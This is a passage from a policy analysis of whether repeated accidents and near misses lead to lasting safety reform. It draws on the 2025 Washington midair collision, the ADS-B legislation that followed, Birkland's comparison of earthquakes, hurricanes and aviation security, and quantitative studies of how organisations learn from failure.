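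In 2022 the group asked the FAA for a smaller change, marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the 2025 collision later happened. The FAA's charting office declined because its rules used that term only for places on the ground. The agency was also supposed to review the chart every year but could not show that it had.

The FAA had the data but did not analyze them in a way that would have revealed the pattern. It had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could compare airports or track trends. An automated tool called ARIA, which scans radar data for risky encounters, flagged 874 of them near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of these as a near mid-air collision, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

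Analysts did follow one measure that made the airport look safer than average. The collision-avoidance system TCAS issued 13.9 climb or descend instructions per 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally. But airliners crossed Route 4 too low for TCAS to issue these instructions. Its simpler "traffic" alerts work at lower altitudes, though about half the airliners using the airport did not record them.

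The Army knew even less, because it took no part in ASIAS, had no programme for studying its helicopters' flight data, and had no hazard reports about the Washington routes from the battalion that flew them. Three of the battalion's pilots told investigators they had assumed that the published heights kept them clear of airliners. FAA data from the 13 months to January 2025 show that about half the helicopters on that part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point. Helicopter operators rarely learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, but one that did find out changed its procedures.

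Lessons from actual collisions had not reached the tower either. After two collisions in 2015, in South Carolina and at San Diego, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use the accidents in controllers' training. All three companies did, but the FAA said it did not intend to and pointed to a course in "threat and error management" that it said every controller had completed by the end of 2017. None of the Washington controllers investigators interviewed had heard the term.

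A near miss at the airport in the 1980s led to an earlier reform. Controllers cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off at about the same time, and the airliner's captain had to abandon his take-off to avoid a collision. The NTSB asked for a published map of helicopter routes, and the FAA issued one in February 1986. But the FAA did not design the routes to keep helicopters apart from airliners, and it left their basic layout unchanged until 2025.

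### Seeing other aircraft: ADS-B Out and ADS-B In

Much of the argument since the collision has been about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its position, usually by satellite, and broadcasts it along with its height and speed. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show nearby traffic on a cockpit display and warn the crew aloud. Since 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in busy airspace, with an exemption for sensitive government flights, but it has never required ADS-B In.

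The NTSB first pressed for ADS-B In, the receiving side of the system, in February 2008, when the FAA was writing its rule on ADS-B Out. The board called it "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at crowded airports by 2020. The FAA planned to finish the rule in 2022, but Congress repealed the instruction in 2018, before the agency had issued anything. The NTSB recommended the equipment for sightseeing and charter aircraft in 2021, after two tour planes collided in Alaska. On 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision, the FAA repeated that its existing requirements were adequate.

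The NTSB's simulations suggest that ADS-B In would have given the airliner's pilots a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds, each with the helicopter's direction and distance. The first would have come 40 seconds earlier than the alert they did hear, "Traffic, traffic," which gave neither direction nor distance. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, so the airliner would have had to get it another way, for instance from the FAA's ground stations, which can relay radar positions to aircraft with receivers.

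Both helicopter pilots carried tablets with an application that displays ADS-B traffic, which could have given them 48 seconds' warning. But they were flying low at night in goggles, probably with the tablets strapped to their thighs, and they would not have heard a spoken alert over the engine because the tablets were not connected to their helmets. The board thought it unlikely that they were using the tablets to look for traffic.

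The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, and accounts differ on why. A syndicated report carried by NDTV cites security concerns. The Defense Department did consider the route sensitive, so the crew was not required to broadcast. But investigators found that Army technicians had set up the equipment incorrectly, so it would not have worked anyway, and that seven more of the battalion's 25 helicopters had stopped broadcasting. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and the airliner had no receiver for the signal.

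### Two bills and one missing vote

In July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. The bill would have required any aircraft that had to broadcast its position to also have ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and would have given the military fewer grounds for switching its broadcasts off, according to AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025.

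The ROTOR Act met resistance in the House. Sam Graves, chairman of the House transport committee, wanted to spare private aircraft the cost and objected to tying aviation to one technology. He also argued that the bill addressed too few of the NTSB's findings. House leaders brought it to the floor under a fast-track procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. According to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*, the vote on 24 February 2026 was 264 to 133, one short of the 265 needed.

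The Pentagon had withdrawn its support the day before. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* quotes the Pentagon's statement that the bill would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". Cruz and Cantwell answered that the bill made exceptions for certain classified flights. The margin was one vote, so either the Pentagon's reversal or the objections over cost could easily have decided the result.

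On 14 April the House passed its own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, by 396 votes to 10. Its sponsors said it addressed all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* reports that the bill also required ADS-B In, but let private pilots use portable receivers and barred the use of ADS-B data for anything except safety and the efficient use of airspace. Those terms won over the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots. Cruz and Cantwell opposed the bill and argued for stronger military accountability.

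The two sides announced an agreement in principle on 17 November 2026. Aircraft that broadcast their position would also have to receive other aircraft's positions, AVweb reports, but the rules for military aircraft were still being negotiated with the Armed Services committees. Cruz said he wanted a law before the end of the year, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee, told the Seattle Times (republished by AviationPros) that no major sticking points remained. There was no bill text yet, and neither chamber appears to have held a final vote by early December 2026.

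The announcement came four days after a technical fault led the FAA to ground flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The fault may have added urgency, but the victims' families had already planned the Capitol gathering where the senators spoke. Homendy told the gathering that the crash could still become "another moment of heartbreak that fades from public attention". Victims' families have been the most persistent advocates, as they were after the MAX crashes. The Air Line Pilots Association wants ADS-B In built into flight decks, so that pilots do not have to rely on tablets, and wants military aircraft to follow FAA rules. The FAA rejected the ADS-B In requirement in 2024, but one of its officials supported it at the NTSB's hearing on the accident.

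### One disaster or a long preparation

The collision can be read as proof that a single disaster prompts reforms that years of data cannot. Controllers had asked for a different route since 2013, and the NTSB had asked for ADS-B In since 2008. After the collision, the FAA took the dangerous part of Route 4 off its charts within 44 days, and each chamber of Congress passed a bill within 15 months. The number of deaths mattered, and the location probably did too, since many members of Congress use that airport.

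But the disaster may also have led to reform quickly because others had done the preparation, an argument that is more convincing for ADS-B In than for the route. Closing a stretch of river to helicopters took little design work, and the FAA could have done it without the controllers' proposal. Requiring new equipment in thousands of aircraft takes technical standards, which an FAA-chartered committee had finished in 2014, and advocates who know the objections. The content of the bills also suggests that preparation mattered. The first cause the NTSB named was the route, which the FAA could change without a new law. Congress concentrated on the equipment, which the board had been recommending for 17 years, although it listed the lack of that equipment only as a contributing factor.

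The near misses at Washington contributed little to that preparation, since the case for ADS-B In came mostly from collisions elsewhere. Having a remedy ready was also not enough. Congress adopted one in 2012 but dropped it in 2018, when there had been no recent disaster to make that difficult.

The Washington near misses played the role of Kingdon's second accident, but only after the collision. On its own, the collision might have looked like the error of one helicopter crew flying too high in the dark. Because data on the near misses already existed, the NTSB could show within six weeks that helicopters and airliners had been coming too close to each other there for years. It called the risk "intolerable" in its urgent recommendations of 11 March 2025, and the FAA closed the route three days later.

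The near misses might have led to more change if the remedy had been less disruptive. A single notice from NASA had been enough to get the charts corrected for the Gipper beacon, but that correction inconvenienced nobody. Nearly four-fifths of the helicopter flights on the routes around Washington National were military, and moving Route 4 would have taken away their direct path along the river. Before January 2025, the only evidence controllers could offer for moving it was encounters in which nobody had been hurt.

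## Earthquakes, hurricanes and attacks on airliners

After an American air crash, one federal board investigates and one federal agency can change the rules. Earthquakes and hurricanes strike different states, which write most of their own building rules, and terrorists can change their methods once they know the defences. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* compares what officials learned from earthquakes, hurricanes and attacks on airliners, and the differences help to show when repeated disasters lead to reform.

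He used testimony to congressional committees, *New York Times* stories and the laws that followed each event. If officials were learning, witnesses and reporters should have discussed causes and remedies as well as damage, and later laws should have dealt with those causes. Events drew attention more easily than they led to learning. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, had already found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field.

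### California's earthquakes

According to Birkland's lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), business promoters played down the danger after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and again after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925. But scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, and after 1925 some local officials accepted that building codes needed earthquake provisions. On 10 March 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach wrecked dozens of schools a few hours after the pupils had gone home. Because the damage was so close to Los Angeles, the danger was harder to deny. A month later the Field Act put the state in charge of approving and inspecting the construction of public schools.

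California's next major package of earthquake laws came almost forty years later. In the meantime structural engineering matured as a discipline, engineers founded the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, and research on the effects of nuclear blasts improved ordinary building practice. The group that would later press for reform therefore grew during a quiet period, partly because of military research unrelated to earthquakes. The 1964 Alaska earthquake then gave this group a major disaster to study. The National Academy of Sciences examined every aspect of it, and the first ideas for a national earthquake policy date from this time.

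When an earthquake struck the San Fernando Valley in February 1971, these specialists could explain what had failed and what to do about it. Birkland matches five state measures to that earthquake, more than to any other.

| Earthquake | Measures he links to it | What they dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act and Riley Act, 1933 | School construction, local building inspection |
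| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault zoning (1972), hospital safety and recording instruments (1973), Seismic Safety Commission (1975), bridge retrofits | Building across active faults, new hospitals, data on shaking, standing advice to the state, older bridges |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Unreinforced masonry law, 1986 | Old brick buildings |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Two state laws, 1986 | A state hazard programme, fire stations and other emergency buildings |
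| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bond issue and hazard mapping, 1990 | Strengthening public buildings, ground likely to slide or liquefy |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital retrofits and oil terminal programme, 1994 | Existing hospitals, marine terminals |

The 1973 hospital law covered new buildings, and the 1994 programme extended the effort to old ones, with deadlines running to 2030. The 1971 earthquake had ruined the newly built Olive View hospital. The structure of its replacement, built to the later standards, survived the 1994 earthquake, although broken water pipes forced an evacuation. Engineers could compare two buildings on the same site in two earthquakes, which is about as close to a controlled test as a disaster allows. Instruments installed under the 1973 law also helped by recording how the ground and buildings moved in each later earthquake.

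Nearly every earthquake in the table led to some law by itself, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim, that reform takes repeated disasters. California passed the Field Act a month after a single earthquake. Repetition seems to have mattered more for how far the rules reached than for whether California acted at all. The state also learned from disasters elsewhere, since two of the 1986 laws followed an earthquake in Mexico.

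The table also leaves out earthquakes that changed little, such as the Kern County earthquake of 1952, which killed only 12 people although it was stronger than any of the four Californian earthquakes best known for prompting reform. Matching each law to the disaster that preceded it may also exaggerate the disaster's influence. Birkland puts Loma Prieta in brackets beside the hazard mapping law, apparently because he was less sure of the link.

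National reform took longer. Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977, 13 years after the Alaska earthquake, in response to that disaster, the San Fernando earthquake and other events. In the mid-1970s, a catastrophic earthquake in China and hopes that scientists would soon predict earthquakes helped the cause. So did Senator Alan Cranston of California and Frank Press, a seismologist who became President Jimmy Carter's science adviser. The Act created a permanent research programme, which gave specialists funding and a reason to appear before Congress in years without an earthquake.

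### Hurricanes and relief money

A hurricane strikes the American mainland in most years, so officials have had many chances to learn. But Birkland found, in a count of congressional testimony, that hurricane witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Earthquake witnesses also talked mainly about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they talked mainly about the national research programme.

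His newspaper evidence shows a similar difference. Between January 1990 and October 2002, the *New York Times* ran 376 stories on hurricanes, of which 363 were about an actual storm, and 345 on earthquakes, of which 135 were about a particular earthquake. Reporters wrote about future threats in 15 per cent of the earthquake stories, but Birkland found so little about future hurricanes that he did not create a category for it. Among stories about an actual event, about 22 on earthquakes (16 per cent) and 15 on hurricanes (4 per cent) discussed mitigation, meaning action taken beforehand to limit damage. The evidence comes from one newspaper, and the gap in percentages partly reflects the daily bulletins that an approaching storm produces.

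Birkland offers several reasons for the difference between earthquake and hurricane policy. Few specialists pressed for a national hurricane programme. Forecasters can warn people in time to leave, so hurricanes cause less dread, and coastal communities get used to preparing for them. Engineers can do much of the work of making buildings safe in earthquakes, while limiting hurricane damage often means telling owners where they may not build. He also reckons that very large hurricanes are rarer than large earthquakes, and they hit scattered places. A hazard that recurs often nationally can therefore be rare for any one government, and a storm in Texas gives Florida's building officials little experience.

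Relief also has political benefits. Members of Congress have supported one another's aid bills since the 1950s, sometimes by making the aid retroactive so that it covered earlier disasters in other districts. Voters can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a stronger roof prevented. A 2005 study estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation saved four, but from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal mitigation grants came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. States could get those grants only after a disaster, although specialists advised the opposite.

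Federal law moved slowly towards mitigation. Congress made flood insurance conditional on local building standards in 1968, created the mitigation grants in 1988 and enlarged them after the Midwest floods of 1993. In 2000 it set up the first programme for mitigation before disasters that covered all natural hazards. In this record, no single storm or flood produced a large change, and Birkland doubted that the laws had changed what officials did. The hurricane specialists got a national windstorm programme in 2004, 27 years after the earthquake programme. Congress modelled it on the earthquake programme and included it in the bill renewing that programme.

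Warnement expected the two fields to differ in the opposite way. In her proposal for a long-term study, she argues that the technical nature of earthquake remedies may discourage groups from mobilising, and that hurricanes are more familiar to the public. Both observations can be true, because a large, worried public can demand help after a storm without knowing how to design a roof, while a few hundred engineers can keep promoting a technical proposal for decades.

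### Florida after Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit the southern suburbs of Miami on 24 August 1992. In Birkland's view, it is the only hurricane that changed state policy as much as the big earthquakes did. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of South Florida's existing building code, and it showed that insurers could not cover losses on that scale.

Florida tightened the South Florida building code and its enforcement, and set up a fund to share insurers' hurricane losses. In 1999 it added a $10 million a year programme to reduce damage, with 40 per cent reserved for mobile homes. In March 2002 a single statewide code, authorised by the legislature in 1998, replaced a patchwork of local codes. That code is still in force, so it passes the ten-year test.

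Hurricane Andrew therefore supports the view that one large disaster can bring lasting reform. But the remedy, stronger buildings, was easier to adopt than most hurricane mitigation because it required engineering and inspection but did not stop anyone from building on the coast. The state could also improve South Florida's existing code instead of writing a new one. Even so, legislators at first exempted much of the Panhandle, in the north-west, from the rules on protecting windows from flying debris, and removed the exemption only after the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005.

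The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responded badly to the same storm, and Birkland writes that the Clinton administration drew a different lesson from this, that fast relief brings large political rewards. Part of the contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes may therefore come from comparing different governments. States and local authorities write building codes, while Congress mostly supplies money, so a count of federal testimony will miss much of what Florida learned. But the earthquake specialists also won more from Congress, so this explains only some of the difference.

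### Attacks on airliners

Between 1969 and 1972 hijackers seized or tried to seize American airliners more than twenty times a year. Many wanted to go to Cuba, and later ones demanded ransom. The hijackings were strictly similar in that nearly all involved a passenger who carried a weapon, or claimed to have one, through an airport that did not check. An FAA task force began work on metal detectors and a profile of likely hijackers in 1969, and in January 1973 the FAA made airlines screen every passenger. Hijackings of American aircraft then almost stopped. But a month after the screening rule, the United States and Cuba each agreed to return or punish hijackers, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to screening.

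Attackers also used bombs, which screening for guns and knives was not designed to find. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists a bomb that killed all 88 people on a flight from Tel Aviv in September 1974, and another in a locker at New York's LaGuardia airport that killed 11 in December 1975. Airports responded to the LaGuardia bombing by moving lockers where staff could watch them. After Lebanese hijackers held a TWA aircraft for two weeks in 1985, Congress made federal air marshals a permanent part of the FAA. These remedies were sensible, but each addressed a different method of attack.

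On 21 December 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground. Yeoman (2002) recounts in *Airline Insecurity* that a presidential commission in 1990 called American aviation security "seriously flawed" and proposed dozens of measures, including better training for screeners and a way to stop a bomber from checking in a suitcase and then not boarding. After learning that some baggage clerks who handled the flight had criminal records, the commission also called for FBI checks on all airport workers. Congress passed an aviation security law that year, but many of the measures were delayed for years or weakened.

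Officials reacted to the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 as if it might be another bombing like Lockerbie. President Bill Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, and within months Congress paid for bomb-detection machines, long before investigators finished tracing the explosion to the fuel tank. The series of apparent bombings that officials were responding to therefore included an accident. The machines were still useful, since bombs were a real danger. But the mistake reinforced the assumption that an attacker would try to smuggle a bomb aboard, and the Gore commission's final report in 1997 did not discuss suicide hijackings.

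On 11 September 2001 the screening rules allowed small knives, and crews were trained to cooperate with hijackers and play for time, which made sense when hijackers wanted to be flown somewhere such as Havana. Airlines flagged about half of the 19 hijackers that morning, but the rules required extra screening only of their checked luggage, as a precaution against bombs. The hijackers of an Air France jet in December 1994 had given warning of the new method, since they appear to have intended to crash it in Paris. But that was a single foreign case, which commandos ended on the ground at Marseille, and it influenced officials less than years of older kinds of hijackings and bombings. That experience had left officials better prepared for familiar attacks, but the crew training based on it left them worse prepared for this one.

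Congress then moved fast, and by 19 November it had passed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration, put federal employees in charge of screening passengers and required airports to check all luggage for explosives. Warnement reports that Birkland, and separately Roger Cobb and David Primo, found that officials had already debated most of these ideas after Pan Am 103 and TWA 800. Checking luggage for explosives would not have stopped the September hijackers, but the stronger cockpit doors that airlines also had to install dealt directly with their method.

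Airport security rules kept responding to the method used in the last attempt. Fortune (2026) describes airport security as built "layer by layer", often after attacks or attempted attacks exposed new weaknesses. In December 2001, a passenger tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe. In 2006, airports limited liquids after British police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives. The agency created in 2001 still exists, but its survival does not prove that officials can anticipate the next kind of attack.

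### What repetition needs

These three histories support Birkland's view that experience accumulates, though less reliably than a count of disasters would imply. Reviewers praised *Lessons of Disaster*, and its publisher quotes one in *Perspectives on Politics* who found it "hard not to become an advocate for aggressive disaster mitigation" after reading it. The compliment points to a weakness, because Birkland's standard for learning in natural hazards is close to the engineers' own goal of mitigation. An official who concludes from Andrew that storm victims need money sooner has also learned something, but that counts for little by this standard. Warnement objects to the method, listing the 2006 book among studies that analysed events one at a time and so could miss their combined effect.

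Comparing the three fields is more persuasive than any single link between a disaster and a law. Earthquake safety had a large professional group, and stronger buildings did not change how faults behaved, so an engineer's lesson from 1971 still held in 1994. Hurricanes were just as stable a hazard, but the field had few specialists and no national programme until 2004. Aviation security had professional staff, and the families of the Pan Am 103 victims kept pressing for reform, but attackers could read about the new defences and try something else. Learning in that field meant looking for weaknesses no one had yet exploited, and past attacks were a poor guide to those.

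A professional group can also lose its place in government. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush ended Project Impact, a FEMA scheme that helped communities prepare for disasters. An earthquake that February had done relatively little damage in Seattle, and Birkland notes that people credited this to the scheme and its active local advocates. But Project Impact was too new for firm evidence that it worked, no law required it, and few local leaders fought to save it. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* dates FEMA's decline from that decision and others made before the September 11 attacks, which then accelerated it. Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, although the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well. Officials with experience of terrorism displaced people who knew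 floods and storms. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave FEMA back the preparedness work it had lost. Defenders of the administration argued that the storm would have overwhelmed any agency.

Aviation security has had a similar loss. After the Lockerbie bombing, an advisory committee brought victims' families and industry together. It had existed for 35 years when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, according to *Aviation Security* by Victims of Pan Am Flight 103.

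## What studies of many accidents find

Historians write about the Federal Aviation Act, NASA's reporting system and the 2020 aircraft certification law because something changed after the accidents. They seldom write about accidents that changed nothing. Famous cases can therefore show how repeated accidents might lead to reform, but not how often they do. To find out how often, researchers have to study every accident, company or country of a given kind, whether or not reform followed.

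### Choosing cases by their outcome

Suppose that 200 industries have serious accidents over 50 years. In 150 of them similar accidents recur, and reform follows in 15. The other 50 have only one accident each, and reform follows in 5. A researcher who studies only the 20 reforms will find repeated accidents before three-quarters of them and may conclude that repetition brings reform. But the reform rate was one in ten in both groups, so repetition made no difference. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain.

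The near misses at Washington show how easily people can overlook a series of incidents that brings no reform. Pilots and controllers had reported them for decades, but few people outside aviation would know about them if the 2025 collision had not led investigators to review the records. Other airports may have similar records that nobody has examined. Birkland reduced this problem by starting from disasters instead of laws, so his comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes and attacks on airliners includes a field where little changed. But three fields are too few to estimate how often disasters lead to reform.

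Nobody has a good estimate of how often disasters lead to reform, and few researchers have measured the combined effect of several disasters. The large studies test parts of the claim that repeated accidents lead to lasting reform. Some measure whether companies have fewer accidents after earlier ones, and others measure whether governments change their policies. The results can easily differ, because an airline can retrain its crews without the majority vote that a law needs.

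### Airlines with varied accidents improved more

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied the 310 commercial airlines that operated in the United States between 1983 and 1997. They used NTSB records of 1,346 accidents and incidents. An incident is an event that threatened safety without causing death, serious injury or substantial damage. Two people read each report and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error, turbulence and poor supervision by the airline.

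They measured variety with an entropy index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose four recent accidents all had the same single cause scores 0. If each had a different cause, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. They calculated the index both across an airline's events and within each event, since one accident may have six causes and another only one.

They then tested whether an airline's previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents the next year. They gave older years less weight and adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits and the number and severity of its recent events. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines) in variety across events was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety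 within events with 0.88 fewer. The relationship was stronger when they left out events that airlines could do little to prevent, such as bird strikes.

The number of earlier events mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with an estimated 0.2 or so fewer events per 100,000 departures, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included variety across events. Airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. But these figures give little support to the idea that airlines learn from the number of accidents alone.

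Haunschild and Sullivan also directly tested whether airlines that had seen more events with a particular cause went on to have fewer with that cause. They found no such improvement across all events. Airlines did improve when the analysis covered only events with a single cause, but not after repeated combinations of two or three causes.

The 12 largest airlines, which had 39 per cent of the events, were an exception, as their rates did not fall after more varied events of their own. The rates of airlines with mixed fleets, a group that includes most of the largest, fell as the industry's total mileage rose. Haunschild and Sullivan take this as a sign that such airlines learn from the rest of the industry, but industry mileage grows nearly every year, so the fall may also reflect better equipment and stricter regulation.

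### Why variety might teach more

One airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents that happened within a year. In one, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics fixed an engine fault but forgot to put the covers back, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline could have blamed either accident alone on one person and stopped there, but after both it looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

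Varied accidents may therefore lead an airline to look beyond the person who made the last mistake to the conditions that made it likely. Haunschild and Sullivan add that investigators with different explanations argue more, which tends to improve the analysis. Consistent with this, airlines with more varied accident histories later had fewer recorded pilot errors. It is unclear from the data whether this is because the airlines had fixed underlying conditions or because the pilots had learned more.

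Haunschild and Sullivan also gave reasons why similar accidents might lead to safety improvements. Repetition attracts attention, simple causes are easier to understand, and a repeated failure is harder to dismiss as random, a point Kingdon also made. When Haunschild and Sullivan tested the argument, it held in their data only for accidents with a single cause.

This finding can be reconciled with the claim that similar accidents lead to reform. The two accidents in the executive's story looked nothing alike, but they were similar in the strict sense because they shared a cause, the pressure to leave on time. They would count as varied on the index, which is based on what investigators wrote about each event.

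It would probably also find variety in the two MAX crashes, because a repair shop had miscalibrated one sensor and something had broken the other. That difference was useful because investigators could have blamed the shop if both sensors had come from it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of agreement: if several cases have only one thing in common, that thing is probably the cause. Investigators learn less from accidents that are alike in every detail, because any of the details might be responsible.

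The most instructive series therefore seems to be one in which the same mechanism fails in different circumstances. The political drawback is that legislators and reporters respond to obvious similarities, and it may take a trained investigator to see the connection between such accidents. A law also needs something definite to require or forbid, and varied accidents are better evidence for general duties, such as the safety management systems that the 2020 Act requires of manufacturers, than for requiring a particular piece of equipment.

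Haunschild and Sullivan measured accident rates, not rules, so their results are about what companies learn. The results support the view that experience accumulates, but count against the idea that more accidents of the same kind are enough to improve safety.

### Railroads, coal mines and rockets

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. As a railroad's accident rate moved away from its aspiration level, the performance it was aiming for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from the accidents and operations of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin attribute this to companies refining what they already do when they are close to their target and searching more widely when they are far from it. A series of accidents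 spread across an industry can therefore teach a company that has had few itself, though companies differ in how readily they learn from it.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, studied the same industry and years to find out how railroads learned from accidents. A railroad might analyse its own accidents or copy what another railroad did after one. It might also adopt recommendations that an outside agency made after a particular accident, or comply with rules that an agency based on patterns across many accidents. Railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, and they did so through the agency's recommendations and rules. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

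This is the closest link in these studies between learning in companies and changes in the rules, and it fits the history of Flight 514, where United's warning to its own pilots did not help TWA's. It shows that agencies can turn a series of accidents into lessons for a whole industry, but not how many accidents an agency needs before it acts. Freight railroads had federal investigators and regulators throughout, so the result is weak evidence about industries without them.

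*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) found that American coal mines became better at preventing disasters by learning from their own and from those at other mines. This supports the idea that companies learn from one another's disasters even when disasters are rare. But coal mining has a federal safety regulator, so some of this apparent learning between mines may have come through its rules.

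In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and what they learned from failure lasted longer. The size of a failure also affected how well they learned. According to a University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), those who "fail spectacularly" often do better in the long run.

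That would favour the explanation that one big shock is enough, but the airline data support it less. Airlines whose recent events had been more severe went on to have higher accident and incident rates. The relationship was reversed only among airlines with uniform fleets. The difference may come from the industries. A failed launch is hard to hide and usually destroys the vehicle, so the organisation has to investigate.

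### A fault in the usual method

Researchers who watch organisations at work tend to find less learning than researchers who use accident records. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations deal with failure, asked executives what share of failures in their companies deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. People who expect blame tend not to report failures. With Anita Tucker, Edmondson also found that hospitals were not learning from the everyday problems nurses ran into.

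Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, offer a statistical reason for the disagreement. Many studies predict whether an organisation will fail next time from its running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of failing, regardless of earlier results, so there was nothing to learn. Yet in one such set, which contained six failures, the method estimated that each past failure had cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, more than the entire 1 per cent chance. The result was statistically significant, as were most of those from 1,000 repetitions.

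The cause is how the totals change. If attempts are grouped by the number of past failures, every complete group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure puts the next attempt into a new group. The group with two past failures, for example, starts just after the second failure and ends with the third. Within each complete group, the failure therefore comes when the total of past successes is highest, so the analysis estimates that successes raise the risk. To fit an overall risk that never rises, it must then estimate that past failures lower the risk. The running totals also grow without limit, which makes the ordinary tests of significance unreliable.

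Bennett and Snyder then applied a method without this fault to liver transplant records, to test whether the outcome of one operation affected the next few. They found no direct evidence that surgeons or hospitals learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely.

They list the airline study, the 2007 railroad study and the rocket study among those that used similar methods, though they did not reanalyse any of them. The rocket study is probably the most exposed to their criticism, because it relied on totals of successes and failures to date. The airline study counted only the previous three years, and its main result concerns the variety of causes, which is not a running total. It has a related weakness, because an airline that has had three unusually bad years will often do better afterwards by chance. Variety rises with the number of events,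 so the index could reflect part of that recovery. Haunschild and Sullivan considered this kind of chance when they tested repeated causes. They thought it unlikely because it should also have reduced repeated causes in events with several causes, and it had not. Their argument answers the objection better for particular causes than for the overall rate.

### Near misses that breed confidence

Airlines with more varied incidents later had fewer of them, just as with accidents, so airlines can learn from events that harm nobody. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that such events can also mislead people. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such conditions unharmed were more willing to drive,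 although the odds of damage were the same for everyone. In another, participants rated a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much closer to a successful manager than to one whose project had failed.

People can read a near miss as a sign of danger, because disaster almost happened, or as a sign of safety, because it didn't. The second reading is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous something is, each safe outcome is some evidence that the danger is small. But participants in the rover experiment knew the odds, so an earlier escape gave them no good reason to change their minds.

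Even when the odds are unknown, a record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Radar recorded 15,214 close encounters near Washington in the three years or so before the 2025 collision, and none ended in a crash. If the true risk had been one collision in 5,000 encounters, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no collision in that period. At that risk, a collision would have been expected roughly every 13 months. The airport's longer history without a collision pointed to a lower risk, but three safe years alone could not rule out a risk of one in 5,000.

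*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* adds evidence from real flights, using 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots. It found that opportunities to learn were especially scarce when an incident resulted from a pilot's poor decision, and that confidential reporting helped. Poor decisions are also the easiest cause to overlook after a safe landing, because the outcome can make them look like good ones.

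Repeated near misses can therefore lead to reform only if someone treats them as failures. Otherwise, they can make people more comfortable with the danger and may make reform less likely.

### Disasters and national policy

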